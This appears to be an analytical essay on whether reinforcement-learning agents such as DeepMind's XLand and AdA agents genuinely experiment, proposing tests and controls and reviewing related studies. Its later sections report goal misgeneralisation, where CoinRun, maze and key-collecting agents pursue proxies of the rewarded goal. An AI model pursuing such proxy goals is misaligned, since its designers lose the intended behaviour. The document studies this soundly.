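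XLand agents couldn't see their reward, so whenever they disturbed their surroundings, they risked undoing a goal they had already satisfied. Ordinary reward could therefore discourage them from touching things, whereas self reward-play rewarded them for changing things.

The method was meant to raise participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward, and it worked well. In agents trained from scratch, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps, and removing self reward-play reduced this significantly. By the end of the second generation, the best agent had reached 91% on the test tasks. After three more generations on ordinary reward, the final agent reached 95%. The XLand agents therefore already had most of the breadth they became known for while training still rewarded them for changing things.

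Later generations could inherit habits through distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns partly by imitating a trained one (the teacher). Training penalises the student more the further its action probabilities are from the teacher's. Each generation from the third to the fifth had a teacher from the generation before it. In an experiment modelled on the third generation, the student imitated its teacher for the first 4 billion steps, then trained on reward alone.

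The training rewards may explain the case study of the three cubes, in which the agent moved the cubes about until their arrangement satisfied its goal and then left them alone. Self reward-play rewards an agent for moving objects until the goal comes true, but it equally rewards spoiling the arrangement afterwards. Ordinary reward favours leaving the cubes in place. The shuffling therefore plausibly began in the first two generations, and the stopping came from the later ones. In another case, an agent without a ramp to its target threw objects around. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may have been increasing the disorder of its surroundings because it didn't know what else to do. Such a habit could easily survive from training that rewarded change.

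Even if the agent's habit of shuffling objects began in self reward-play, ordinary reward could have maintained it. Three generations of training on ordinary reward was long enough to weaken the habit if it had lowered the agent's score, and rearranging objects for a while is better than standing still if it sometimes succeeds.

An early period of imitation can still affect an agent's performance 18 billion frames after it ends. After 22 billion frames of training, a large AdA network that had imitated a teacher for the first 4 billion still scored clearly higher than an identical network trained without a teacher. This is only a rough indication of how long imitation's effects can last, because the comparison is of scores, not particular habits.

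The published XLand ablations don't separate the possibilities. In the later-generation experiments, DeepMind's team removed the automatic tuning of a population of agents, the part of the network dedicated to handling goals, and the dynamic choice of tasks, but every version still learned from a teacher trained with self reward-play.

It would help to train a line of agents without self reward-play in any generation, then compare how often they and the original line shuffle objects in the same probe tasks, which are held-out tasks designed to reveal one behaviour. If the new agents shuffle as much as the original line, ordinary reward was enough to produce the behaviour, but if they rarely do, it depended on the exploration objective. A fair comparison would need similar participation in both lines, because agents that never learned to handle cubes will not shuffle them either. To reach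 that level, the line without self reward-play might need much longer training or some other aid that doesn't reward change.

An easier check would use saved copies of the original agents from each generation. If shuffling was frequent at the end of the second generation and then steadily declined, that would suggest later agents inherited the habit and gradually lost it. If shuffling was rare at that point and became common later, ordinary reward probably produced it. A constant rate would not settle the question, since either imitation or ordinary reward could maintain it.

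AdA already gives a partial answer. Neither AdA nor its teacher was trained with self reward-play, the kind of extra reward DeepMind used in XLand's early generations, yet AdA still tried out combinations of objects. Such behaviour can therefore arise without that reward. But AdA had repeated trials, hidden rules and a view of its own reward, so its results can't show why the XLand agents experimented.

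Two other XLand behaviours, recognising rewarding states and switching between the options of a goal, received more direct help than the word "emergent" suggests. Part of the network learned, from correct answers supplied during training, to predict which statements in the goal were currently true. This trained the agent to recognise the states that bring reward, though it never saw the reward itself. The network also estimated separately how much reward each option would bring, and moved its attention to an option whose estimate was higher than that for the whole goal. The agent still had to learn to make accurate estimates, but the designers supplied the mechanism for switching.

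The claim that "no reward term refers to this behaviour" is true of XLand only in the narrow sense that no term referred to cubes or experiments. For two generations, agents were rewarded only for changing whether the goal held, which is very close to this behaviour.

### Exploration without a bonus

Two recent studies examine algorithms that explore without an extra reward for exploring, and both trace the exploration to something in the training objective.

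Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an algorithm that gives an agent a single goal state and no reward from the environment. One part of the algorithm, the critic, learns representations, which are lists of numbers describing states, by learning to tell which states tend to follow which actions. The other part, the actor, chooses actions that seem likely to lead to the goal. Under an assumption about how well the critic has learned, they prove that the actor is in effect maximising an internal reward for visiting states that resemble the goal:

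$$\psi(s)^\top \psi(g),$$

where $\psi(s)$ is the representation of a state and $\psi(g)$ that of the goal. The product is high when the two point in similar directions.

This produces exploration because the critic barely distinguishes between states at the start, so they all resemble the goal. As the agent visits places that don't contain the goal, the critic learns to distinguish them, and their resemblance to the goal fades. Unvisited places still resemble the goal, so the agent goes there next. Once the agent has found the goal, the states along the successful path come to resemble it more, and the agent keeps to that path.

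The team tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They replaced the neural network with a table containing one representation per state. Before the agent reached the goal, the representations of the states it visited most became less similar to the goal's, and afterwards they became more similar. When the researchers replaced the representations with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. Exploration therefore depended on compact representations, not on a neural network or the learning objective alone.

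They also intervened in a maze of four rooms by giving a patch of floor the same representation as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and often made a detour through it on the way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room. These interventions are good evidence that the resemblance causes the behaviour, though the experiments cover only goal-reaching tasks. Randomness alone would not explain why the agent heads for such a patch, although the actor's objective includes a term that favours choosing actions more randomly.

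The second study, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (2026), starts from the same observation as the lever example, that exploring is worthwhile only for someone who gets to try again. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues propose an objective called ReMax, which scores a policy by the best result among several draws from it instead of the average.

In their example there are two arms, and exactly one of them pays 1. It is arm A with probability 0.75 and arm B with probability 0.25. For a single draw, the best policy always chooses A and expects 0.75. If the score is the better of two independent draws, and the policy chooses A with probability $p$, the expected score is

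$$0.75\,[1-(1-p)^2] + 0.25\,[1-p^2].$$

This is highest at $p = 0.75$, where it is about 0.81, while always choosing A still gives 0.75. Maximising reward now favours a policy that varies its choices, even without a bonus for variation. Learning from the first draw would still work better, because an agent with memory could try A, then try B if A gave no reward, and find the reward every time.

Nishimori and colleagues built ReMax into a standard training algorithm, PPO, and allowed fractional numbers of draws. On four simplified Atari games, with 10 million steps of training and ten runs per method, the new version did best with 1.2 to 1.4 draws. It scored higher overall than versions of PPO with exploration bonuses. Its actions also stayed more varied during training on Breakout, the game where the team measured this.

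On Craftax, a much larger game of survival and exploration, the team trained each agent for a billion steps and repeated this five times. The new version earned 11.87% of the maximum reward at a setting of 1.2 and 10.79% at 1.4. PPO earned 9.31% without a bonus, and between 11.66% and 11.85% with the usual bonus for varied actions. At 1.2, the new version matched PPO with the bonus but did not clearly beat it.

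Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour in these games looked more like random variation than a sustained search for information. Such undirected variation is the weakest form of what people call experimentation. For the final scores on the simplified Atari games, the team switched off the randomness and had each PPO agent take its most probable action at every step. The trained agents therefore did not need to explore, although exploration had helped to train them.

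The goal-seeking algorithm has a similar limit. Its agent turns towards new places because training keeps changing the representations, so this exploration stops once training ends and the weights are fixed.

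## Testing whether the behaviour is experimentation

In the XLand episode that looks most like experimentation, the agent starts in a large open room where it can reach little besides a black cube, a purple cube and a yellow cube. Its goal is to get the purple cube near both of the others without the black and yellow cubes being near each other. A line with the purple cube in the middle satisfies this.

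The goal contains only three statements, and one of their eight combinations of true and false earns reward. But Stooke and colleagues point out that far fewer than one in eight of the possible physical arrangements earn it. An agent that pushed cubes around a big room at random would rarely produce the right line.

The agent begins by bringing the cubes together. About ten seconds in, when the black and yellow cubes are too close to each other, it looks at the cubes and starts to rearrange them. It repeats this for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds the arrangement satisfies the goal, and the agent looks at the cubes once more and stops. The trial lasts two minutes, so stopping there can earn reward for the remaining 70 seconds. The agent can't see its reward, so it could have recognised its success only from the images.

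Stooke and colleagues suggest that this behaviour, in which the agent moves objects about and checks whether that worked, may be a fallback.

In a second episode, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor. No ramp leads up to the floor, which never happened in training. The agent walks around looking for a way up and then throws objects around. After about five seconds, a slab it threw comes to rest partly on the raised floor. The agent freezes the slab with its gadget, walks up it and reaches the pyramid.

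Stooke and colleagues give two readings of the throwing. The agent may have been throwing objects to find out whether there was a ramp underneath them, or it may merely have been disturbing the scene, in which case the slab landed where it did by luck. Freezing the slab looks more purposeful than throwing it, but the agent froze it after it had landed, so the freezing fits both readings.

The third case is Wrong Pair Disappears, the AdA task in which one hidden rule creates the black cube and another ruins the trial. The room also has one-way drops and limited visibility. With only one or two trials, AdA tries combinations and reaches either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it goes to the right objects more directly, and with eight, its last-trial score is close to that of a copy with extra training on the test tasks.

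*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes this as "structured hypothesis-driven exploration", a much stronger description than "fallback". The improvement alone doesn't justify the stronger description, because an agent that tried pairs in an arbitrary order and remembered which one worked would also improve.

### What a single episode can establish

The cube example is a single episode, so it shows that this agent can reach the right arrangement and then leave it alone, but not how often it does so or why it stopped.

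Suppose an agent shuffles cubes for a while and then stops for no particular reason, usually with the cubes in a wrong arrangement. In a large enough set of recordings, it will sometimes stop at the right arrangement, and those recordings will look exactly as if the agent had recognised it. Stooke and colleagues picked their case studies because the behaviour was interesting, so to judge the cube episode, a reader would need to know how many other episodes there were, and in how many the agent stopped too early or never stopped.

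Scores also vary by chance, because AdA starts each trial facing a random direction and its policy is partly random. When DeepMind's team ran it repeatedly on the same tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score was as high as 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the reward of the copy with extra training. Averaging over 50 runs reduced this to at most 0.06.

A tester can learn much more from the cube puzzle by interfering with it. Once the agent has stopped, the tester can slide the yellow cube up against the black one while the agent watches. The agent should start again if it judges the arrangement by looking, but not if it had merely stopped. The tester can also begin some trials with the cubes already in line and see whether the agent leaves them alone.

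The ramp case needs a different change, such as making some of the loose objects large enough to hide a ramp and others too small. An agent looking for a hidden ramp should move the large objects first and stop searching a spot once it has seen the bare floor there. There is no reason to expect either behaviour from an agent that is only disturbing the scene. However, the tester would have to make sure that the large objects aren't easier to grab.

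### Five tests

These changes are special cases of five tests. Each test compares the same agent, with fixed weights, across many episodes that differ in one respect.

An agent that experiments should experiment more when it knows less. AdA's hand-designed tasks include pairs that could test this. Irreversible Production, a task with several dead ends, has one version with hidden rules and another with visible rules, both set in the same room. If AdA tries out combinations because it doesn't know the rules, it should try fewer when it can read them. The published results compare scores, but this test needs a count of the combinations AdA tried before it found the solution. The two versions should differ only in what the agent knows, because an agent may also move objects about more in a room that is harder or less familiar.

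An agent that is experimenting should also stop once it has the answer. If the agent receives its reward as an input, as AdA does, stopping at success is weak evidence of experimentation, because the agent may simply be reacting to the reward. A better test is to give it the answer some other way. DeepMind's team did this by showing AdA a first trial in which a more highly trained agent solved the task, from that agent's point of view. In one task, which required bringing together two objects of the same colour, AdA normally tried different objects, but after the demonstration it triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. When the solution took three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went on exploring.

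We would expect this from an agent that explores to fill gaps in its knowledge. But the objects started in the same places in every trial, so AdA could also have done well by copying the demonstrator's route. Moving the objects after the demonstration would distinguish between the two explanations.

The third test is whether the agent avoids repeating failed attempts. In AdA's task 3 Spheres Jumbled, holding the right one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Suppose it always reaches one, and returns to the right one if it remembers finding it. An agent that remembers all its failures succeeds in one third of first trials, two thirds of second trials and every third trial. An agent that remembers only the latest trial does equally well in the first two, but succeeds in five sixths of third trials. An agent without any memory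 succeeds in one third of trials throughout. An improvement from the first trial to the second could therefore come from a very short memory, and the third trial is needed to tell whether the agent remembers earlier failures too.

The fourth test is whether the agent favours informative actions when the alternatives are equally likely to bring reward. The main difficulty is that informative actions are usually also new, so an agent that just favours novelty could pass. The test therefore needs some choices in which the familiar action is the informative one. For example, the agent could choose between a red switch that did nothing the many times it was pressed in other rooms and a new green switch that visibly has no wires. People can make finer distinctions than this. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Jiang and Lucas in which people chose tests informative about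 the general kind of rule at work over tests that served the immediate task.

Finally, what the agent finds out should change what it does later. AdA's Same Signature tasks suit this test because they share one layout, one goal and the same number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. In one, two objects of matching colour create the goal object. Another requires three rules in turn, and in a third, two of the three rules lead to dead ends. If AdA's later behaviour differs consistently between these tasks, the difference must come from what it observed. The tester can then check whether each difference makes sense, since an agent might react to a dead end by doing something different but no more sensible.

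Using evidence has several parts, and an agent can fail at one while managing the others. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) let agents disturb a simulated biological network, diagnose a hidden fault and design a repair. It found that "agents can fix systems they cannot explain", and that they may collect the evidence they need without reaching the right conclusion. A tester who looked only at the repair would miss this. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a language model uses some turns to test objects on a machine and others to announce which objects matter and what the rule is, so a tester can score its choice of tests separately from its conclusion.

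If an agent passes the tests for stopping and for not repeating failures but shows no preference for informative actions, it is doing trial and error.

### Four objects and one working pair

The tests differ greatly in how many episodes they need. Suppose a room contains four objects, and the door opens when the agent brings the right two together. There are six possible pairs, each equally likely to be right. An agent that picks a pair at random every time needs six attempts on average. An agent that goes through the pairs in a fixed order, called a sweep, needs between one and six attempts, with an average of 3.5.

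An obvious measure is how often the door opens within three attempts. For the random agent this is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^3 \approx 42\%,$$

and for the sweep it is 50%. These are so close that a tester would need about 250 rooms to have an 80% chance of telling the sweep from random choice, even with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Repeats separate the two much sooner. After a failed first attempt, the random agent picks the same pair again one time in six, while the sweep never does. The probability that the random agent makes 17 second attempts without a single repeat is

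$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{17} \approx 4.5\%.$$

First attempts fail in five rooms out of six, so it takes only about 20 rooms to collect 17 second attempts.

But the absence of repeats doesn't show that the agent reasons from evidence, because the sweep also avoids repeats and responds only to whether the door is open. To tell the two apart, the tester can give a clue before the first attempt, showing that one object, say the black cube, plays no part. This excludes the three pairs that contain it. An agent that uses the clue has three pairs left and needs two attempts on average. The sweep still needs 3.5, provided the tester varies which object the clue excludes.

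| How the agent chooses | Average attempts without the clue | Average attempts with the clue |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the clue | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed sweep, ignoring the clue | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| At random among the pairs the clue allows | 6 | 3 |
| Uses the clue and never repeats a failure | 3.5 | 2 |

The third agent in the table uses the clue but forgets its failures, so using evidence and avoiding repeats are separate abilities. The first attempt is the quickest way to check whether an agent uses the clue, because an agent that ignores it starts with an excluded pair half the time. Such an agent would avoid starting with an excluded pair in five rooms in a row only 3% of the time.

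To find out whether the agent will look for a clue when it isn't given one, the tester can add a stand that lights up when an object from the right pair is placed on it. Each object belongs to three of the six pairs, so using the stand once leaves three possible pairs whether or not it lights up, a gain of 1 bit. Trying a pair gains only 0.65 bits on average. If using the stand takes as long as one attempt, finding the right pair takes the equivalent of three attempts on average, compared with 3.5 without the stand. If using the stand takes as long as two attempts, the average rises to four. An agent that weighs information against the time needed to get it will therefore use the stand when it is quick and go straight to trying pairs when it is slow.

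### Controls

Each control removes one other explanation for a good result.

The simplest test compares the agent with random actions, but the tester has to choose those actions at the right level. A program that sends random movement commands will hardly ever pick up two objects, so almost any trained agent will look purposeful beside it. In the four-object room, the tester should compare the agent with a program that moves competently but picks pairs of objects at random. The tester should also include a program that tries the pairs in a fixed order, since this beats random choice without using any evidence about the objects.

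Showing the rules in some episodes and hiding them in others tests for experimentation only if the agent can use the rules. An agent that ignores the displayed rules will explore equally in both versions, and the tester might wrongly conclude that its exploration is unrelated to uncertainty. The tester can guard against this by first checking that visible rules improve the agent's score on the first trial.

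Erasing the agent's memory between trials shows whether its improvement depends on memory. In the four-object room, an agent with one attempt per trial should then repeat a failed pair one time in six if it otherwise chooses at random. If it still never repeats, something other than memory is helping it avoid the failed pair, such as a mark left on the objects. An agent that tries pairs in a fixed order and relies on memory to keep its place would start from the first pair every time, so it would always repeat. For an agent like AdA, which receives the number of trials remaining, the tester should reset that number too. Otherwise the agent might behave oddly just because it never encountered an empty memory in a later trial during training.

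Another control replaces the agent's own experiment with a recording of someone else's. If the agent solves the task equally well, it can use evidence, but choosing its own experiments didn't help. If it does worse, its own experiments may have been better suited to getting the information it needed, or the recording may just be unfamiliar input, so this result is harder to interpret.

The last control is to penalise experiments or make them useless. If the light on the stand comes on at random, an agent with several trials should learn to leave the stand alone. An agent that keeps using it probably has a habit of using stands.

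As with the two levers, an agent has more reason to give up reward for information in the first of eight trials than when it has only one trial. AdA could see how many trials it had, yet its first-trial scores on the held-out tasks were almost identical in the two cases. DeepMind's team suggests that this may be the best policy for these tasks, or that training may have discouraged giving up reward for information, because it counted the reward from every trial and gave later reward less weight. AdA may still have behaved differently in the two cases, since it could have explored more without losing reward. But the scores aren't evidence that it gives up reward for information, and without such evidence "hypothesis-driven" seems too strong.

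### Agents that choose causal interventions

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared experiments chosen by the agent with random ones, on tasks much simpler than XLand's. Each task is a small network of five quantities, in which any quantity may raise, lower or have no effect on later ones. One quantity is hidden from the agent. For four steps, the agent picks a visible quantity, the environment sets it to 5, and the agent sees the resulting values of the other visible quantities. At the fifth step, the environment sets one quantity to −5 and tells the agent which. The agent then picks the quantity it expects to be highest and receives that quantity's value as its reward.

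For example, suppose that A has a positive effect on B and a negative effect on C, so setting A to 5 raises B and lowers C. When the environment sets A to −5 at the last step, B falls and C rises, so the agent should pick C. The earlier steps always use 5 and the last step always uses −5, so the agent can't succeed by picking the variable it saw rise earlier.

The team trained a recurrent network on many such tasks and then tested it, with its weights fixed, on 408 causal networks. None of these had occurred in training, even with the quantities relabelled. A comparison agent trained in the same way but intervened at random. This is a good comparison because the random agent could also learn to draw conclusions from the evidence it got. The agent that chose its own interventions earned significantly more reward. It also did so with six quantities instead of five, and when effects were not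 simple multiples of their causes.

There is also good evidence that what the agents saw affected their final answers. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and only avoiding the quantity at −5 earns about 0. A standard learning agent without memory scored 0.08. To pick the highest quantity consistently, an agent has to know how this particular network works, which it can only learn from the earlier steps.

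Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the agent makes "tailored, non-random choices" about its interventions, but the comparison with random choice supports "non-random" better than "tailored". The agent has four steps and four visible quantities, and the team notes that without noise, setting each visible quantity once is generally enough to work out the network. The agent can therefore get the information it needs by sweeping through all four, whatever the earlier results were. Random choice covers all four only 9% of the time and reaches 2.7 on average. A sweep would probably beat random choice too, so an agent that had learned the sweep would produce the same published result.

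Adding the sweep as a comparison could settle whether the behaviour is experimentation, as could changing the result of the first intervention to see whether the agent picks a different second one. Allowing only two steps would also help, because the best second intervention may then depend on the first result.

### Children, adults and programs on the same tasks

Several psychological studies of experimentation in children now use tasks that a program can also do. In *Exploring Exploration* (2020), Kosoy, Collins and colleagues had children navigate mazes in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment for training agents, using the same four movements an agent would have. The children first explored freely, then looked for a sweet in a maze with the same layout. Those who had explored least, about 22% of the maze, took 95 steps on average to find it. Those who had explored about 44% took 89, and those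 who had explored up to 71% took 66.

This suggests that the children used what they had learned, though a child who is good with the controls would probably both explore more and find the sweet sooner. Changing the layout for half of the children would show which explanation is right, because their earlier exploration would no longer help them. The data were preliminary. The team expected most trained agents to search less systematically than children, but reported no results from agents.

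*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a later study, uses a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the kind of rule, the machine needs either any single blicket or two together. The researchers gave the machine and three blocks to 85 children aged four and five. Some had first seen demonstrations of both kinds of rule, while others had seen only ambiguous demonstrations.

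The children first lit the machine after an average of 12 to 24 seconds, depending on the group, and then carried on for several minutes. They averaged 9 to 15 checks but tried only about four or five different combinations, so many checks were repeats. About two thirds of the children tried the same blocks in a different order.

These children may have had good reasons to repeat themselves and continue after success, although both count against them in the tests above. They had been asked to find out how the machine works, and lighting it once wasn't enough to learn that. Repeating a combination also makes sense if a child suspects that the machine is unreliable or that the order of the blocks matters. Kosoy and colleagues favour this explanation over the idea that the children were choosing the best action but making some random mistakes, and a few of the recorded sequences fit it well.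 In one, a child quickly found the rule and then seemed to check whether order or chance mattered.

More recent modelling offers some support for this. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) fitted several models to children's attempts to open five boxes. Only a model that allowed for both doubt about the evidence and new hypotheses along the way closely reproduced the spread in the number of attempts the children needed.

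Even so, the children weren't especially efficient. Only 32% of those who had seen ambiguous demonstrations collected enough evidence to settle which blocks were blickets, compared with 71% of those who had seen both kinds of rule. A program designed to use as few checks as possible needs about 3.5 on average. But the program is limited to the two kinds of rule, and the children may have considered others, which would have made their task harder.

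It is easier to tell whether repeating an action is reasonable for a trained agent than for a four-year-old. A tester can look up how often machines failed at random in the agent's training, but can't know everything a child has learned about unreliable toys. If the machines never failed at random, the agent had no reason from its training to try the same thing twice.

Kosoy and colleagues also describe how this machine could mislead someone who trains an agent on it. The machine lights up under either kind of rule when all three blocks are on it, so an agent rewarded for lighting it would learn to put on every block every time and would get a perfect score without exploring. Rewarding the agent for naming the blickets would probably produce something like the efficient program.

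The most informative follow-up, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), gave 306 adults a similar machine with four objects, two of which mattered. One third of them chose their own tests. Another third each watched a recording of one of those people's tests and results. The remaining third proposed tests but were shown the results of someone else's.

When the machine needed both objects together, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched recordings and 12% of those who only proposed tests. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people learn best when they both choose a test and see its result. A simpler explanation for the proposers' low score is that some may have mistaken the outcomes they saw for the results of their own proposals.

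The gap between choosing and watching can't come from how informative the tests were, because each person who watched saw the same evidence as the person they were paired with. So in the control with recorded experiments, an agent that does worse with another agent's recording doesn't necessarily choose better experiments. To show that it does, the tester has to measure how informative the experiments are.

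Samiei and colleagues do this by counting the explanations that remain possible after each test. There are 32 at the start, since any set of the four objects might matter and either kind of rule might apply. If $N_{t-1}$ explanations fit the evidence before test $t$, and $N_t$ fit it afterwards, the test gained

$$\log_2 \frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}$$

bits. A test that leaves 8 explanations out of 32 gains 2 bits, and repeating it gains nothing.

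The team also ran six language models from 2025 on the machine. When both objects were necessary, GPT-5 found the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 games, compared with 34 of 51 for the adults who chose their own tests. The weakest model, DeepSeek's chat model, did so in one of 24. In the games it solved, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, while the six best adults used 8.5. A score for correct answers alone would have hidden this difference.

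## Testing whether many narrow skills explain the results

An agent can pass tests of experimentation in every kind of room a tester builds by using a separate search routine for each kind. On tasks like those in training, these routines score the same as one general behaviour, and recordings of the two can look alike.

The collection of skills doesn't have to be huge, because XLand's generator builds all its games from the same 200 or so statements. An agent with one routine for making each statement true, and a rule for choosing which routine to run next, would earn reward in many of those games. It would struggle mainly where the statements interfere with one another, as in the three-cube puzzle, where bringing the purple cube close to the other two tends to bring those two together.

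A single narrow rule can look general as well, if it relies on something that accompanied reward throughout training.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the only reward came from a coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After the agents had learned to reach the coin reliably, the team moved it to random places within reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation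 but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

Running to the end and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two behaviours. But when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and more randomness increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, tested a milder change. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

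Other tasks need more variation. Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. These agents still went to the corner when the cheese was placed elsewhere. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

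One reason agents learn the wrong goal is that ordinary training maximises average reward. If only one level in a thousand separates the coin from the end of the level, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses training that minimises worst-case regret instead. In theory, an agent can misgeneralise its goal while approximately maximising average reward, but not while approximately minimising worst-case regret. In experiments on generated grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust than random sampling, although it didn't always find the policy the theory describes. AdA's curriculum also favoured tasks with high estimated regret, which may have given it some protection, although a curriculum can only select tasks that the generator produces.

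A score can be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would touch the coin if it could not see it.

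### Breakdown and competent failure

An agent that has memorised a routine fails differently from one that has learned the wrong goal. Suppose an agent has learned to cross a small grid to a reward on a fixed square. If it memorised the route, it may get stuck when the tester moves its starting point. If it learned to head for that square, it will get there from any starting point, but it will also keep going there after the tester moves the reward.

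Langosco and colleagues turned this difference into a calculation. Given a recorded path $\tau$, they asked how probable it would be for an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals $R$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the weight given to each goal beforehand. They compared this with the probability of the same path for a "device", a policy that isn't optimising anything, again averaged over the possibilities. Low reward combined with a higher probability under the first explanation indicates goal misgeneralisation. In their grid world, the policy that headed for the reward's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and the one with the memorised route had about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals and becomes impractical in large environments, but the distinction is still useful when watching recordings.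 A breakdown suggests a routine tied to particular tasks, while competent failure suggests a behaviour that transfers but follows the wrong cue.

Competent behaviour on unfamiliar tasks is therefore weak evidence that training taught what its designers intended. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then gave them mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes they had never seen. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, then used the scores to predict its other choices. The predictions were correct about which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs. The agents had coherent preferences between objects, even though training had not rewarded them for having any.

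It is also hard to predict which cue an agent will follow. These agents generally relied more on shape than on colour, but an agent that Langosco's team trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Brown and Young trained most of their agents on two goals in sequence. After the second stage, agents often still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when the two goals had no feature in common. This makes it more plausible that XLand's agents kept a habit of disturbing objects from the early generations, when training rewarded them for changing things. However, Brown and Young's maze agents were much smaller than XLand's and had far simpler tasks.

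### Changing one feature at a time

Moving the coin is a test by intervention, in which the tester changes one feature that usually goes with reward and leaves the rest alone. Each change can rule out only the explanations that predict a different result from the one observed. After the coin was moved, the CoinRun agents might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but the agent went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

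Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of recognising experimentation. An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent benefited from picking up every key. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue a means to reward as an end in itself. An agent could learn to treat moving objects around the same way if that had usually led to reward.

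The tester should also vary details that don't matter and check that the agent's behaviour stays the same. For example, Blüml and colleagues include a version of Space Invaders with the protective shields moved one or three pixels to the right, which people often fail to notice. To test a claim about experimentation, the tester could change the colour of the walls. If the agent then starts repeating failed attempts, its search may depend on how the room looks. It may also just have trouble seeing, so the tester should first check that it can still find and pick up objects in the recoloured room.

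Changing the goal midway tests whether the agent keeps responding to its goal or settles on a course of action at the start. Stooke and colleagues tried this on 500 held-out XLand tasks, with trials 50% longer than usual. The agent pursued one goal for the first third of the trial, which did not count towards its score, and a different goal for the remaining 900 steps. For comparison, they also ran the agent with its memory erased when the goal changed, as if the trial had just begun. The agent scored almost exactly the same with or without its memory erased, even though goals had never changed during a trial in training.

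This is good evidence that the agent doesn't get stuck on its first goal. But every goal in the test was a single statement and the other players did nothing, so the agent never had to combine statements or deal with an opponent whose goal conflicted with its own. An agent with one routine per statement would pass easily by switching routines when the goal changed.

The equal scores are also slightly disappointing, because the agent that kept its memory had already spent 450 steps in the room and could have learned where things were. If it used that knowledge, it should have had a head start over the copy with no memory. Perhaps the tasks were too easy for a head start to matter, or confusion from the old goal cancelled it out. The result gives no sign that the agent used what it had seen before the change.

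A harder version of the three-cube puzzle could start by requiring only that the purple cube be near both of the others. Once the agent had achieved this by putting all three cubes in a heap, the tester would also require the black and yellow cubes to be apart. The agent would then have to move those two apart while keeping both near the purple cube, which would be much harder for a set of separate routines.

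### What fast fine-tuning shows

The claim that XLand's agent learns quickly is based on its results after another 100 million steps of training on a single new task. Stooke and colleagues tested this on several hand-designed tasks and report the results as a share of 900, the maximum reward for a trial.

| Agent | Average share of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| New network after 100 million steps on the task | 9% |
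| XLand agent without further training | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million steps on the task | 77% |

Even a perfect player needs some time to reach the objects, so all three agents were closer to the best possible score than these figures suggest.

The comparison with a new network shows that XLand training was useful, but not which part of it was. A new network has to learn to interpret images, walk, pick things up and connect its coded goal with objects in the room. If it never reaches a rewarding state by accident, it has nothing to learn from. An agent with a separate routine for each statement would start with all of these abilities and would probably also learn much faster than a new network.

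To find out whether experimentation contributes anything, the tester needs a comparison agent that sees and moves as well as the original but doesn't experiment. The tester could train a network for as long as the original agent on XLand games in which the solution is always visible. If both agents learned equally fast on tasks that require searching, their speed would come from reusable skills such as walking and grasping. If the original agent learned faster on those tasks but not on others, experimentation would be the more likely reason.

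In one task, the agent has to get another player onto a particular floor. The other player wants to be near the agent, so the agent only has to walk there and let the player follow. The agent never managed this before fine-tuning. It can't see the other player's goal, and Stooke and colleagues say it could only have succeeded by experimenting with the player's behaviour, which it did not do. This counts against a general habit of experimenting, because the agent tries things out with cubes but not with players.

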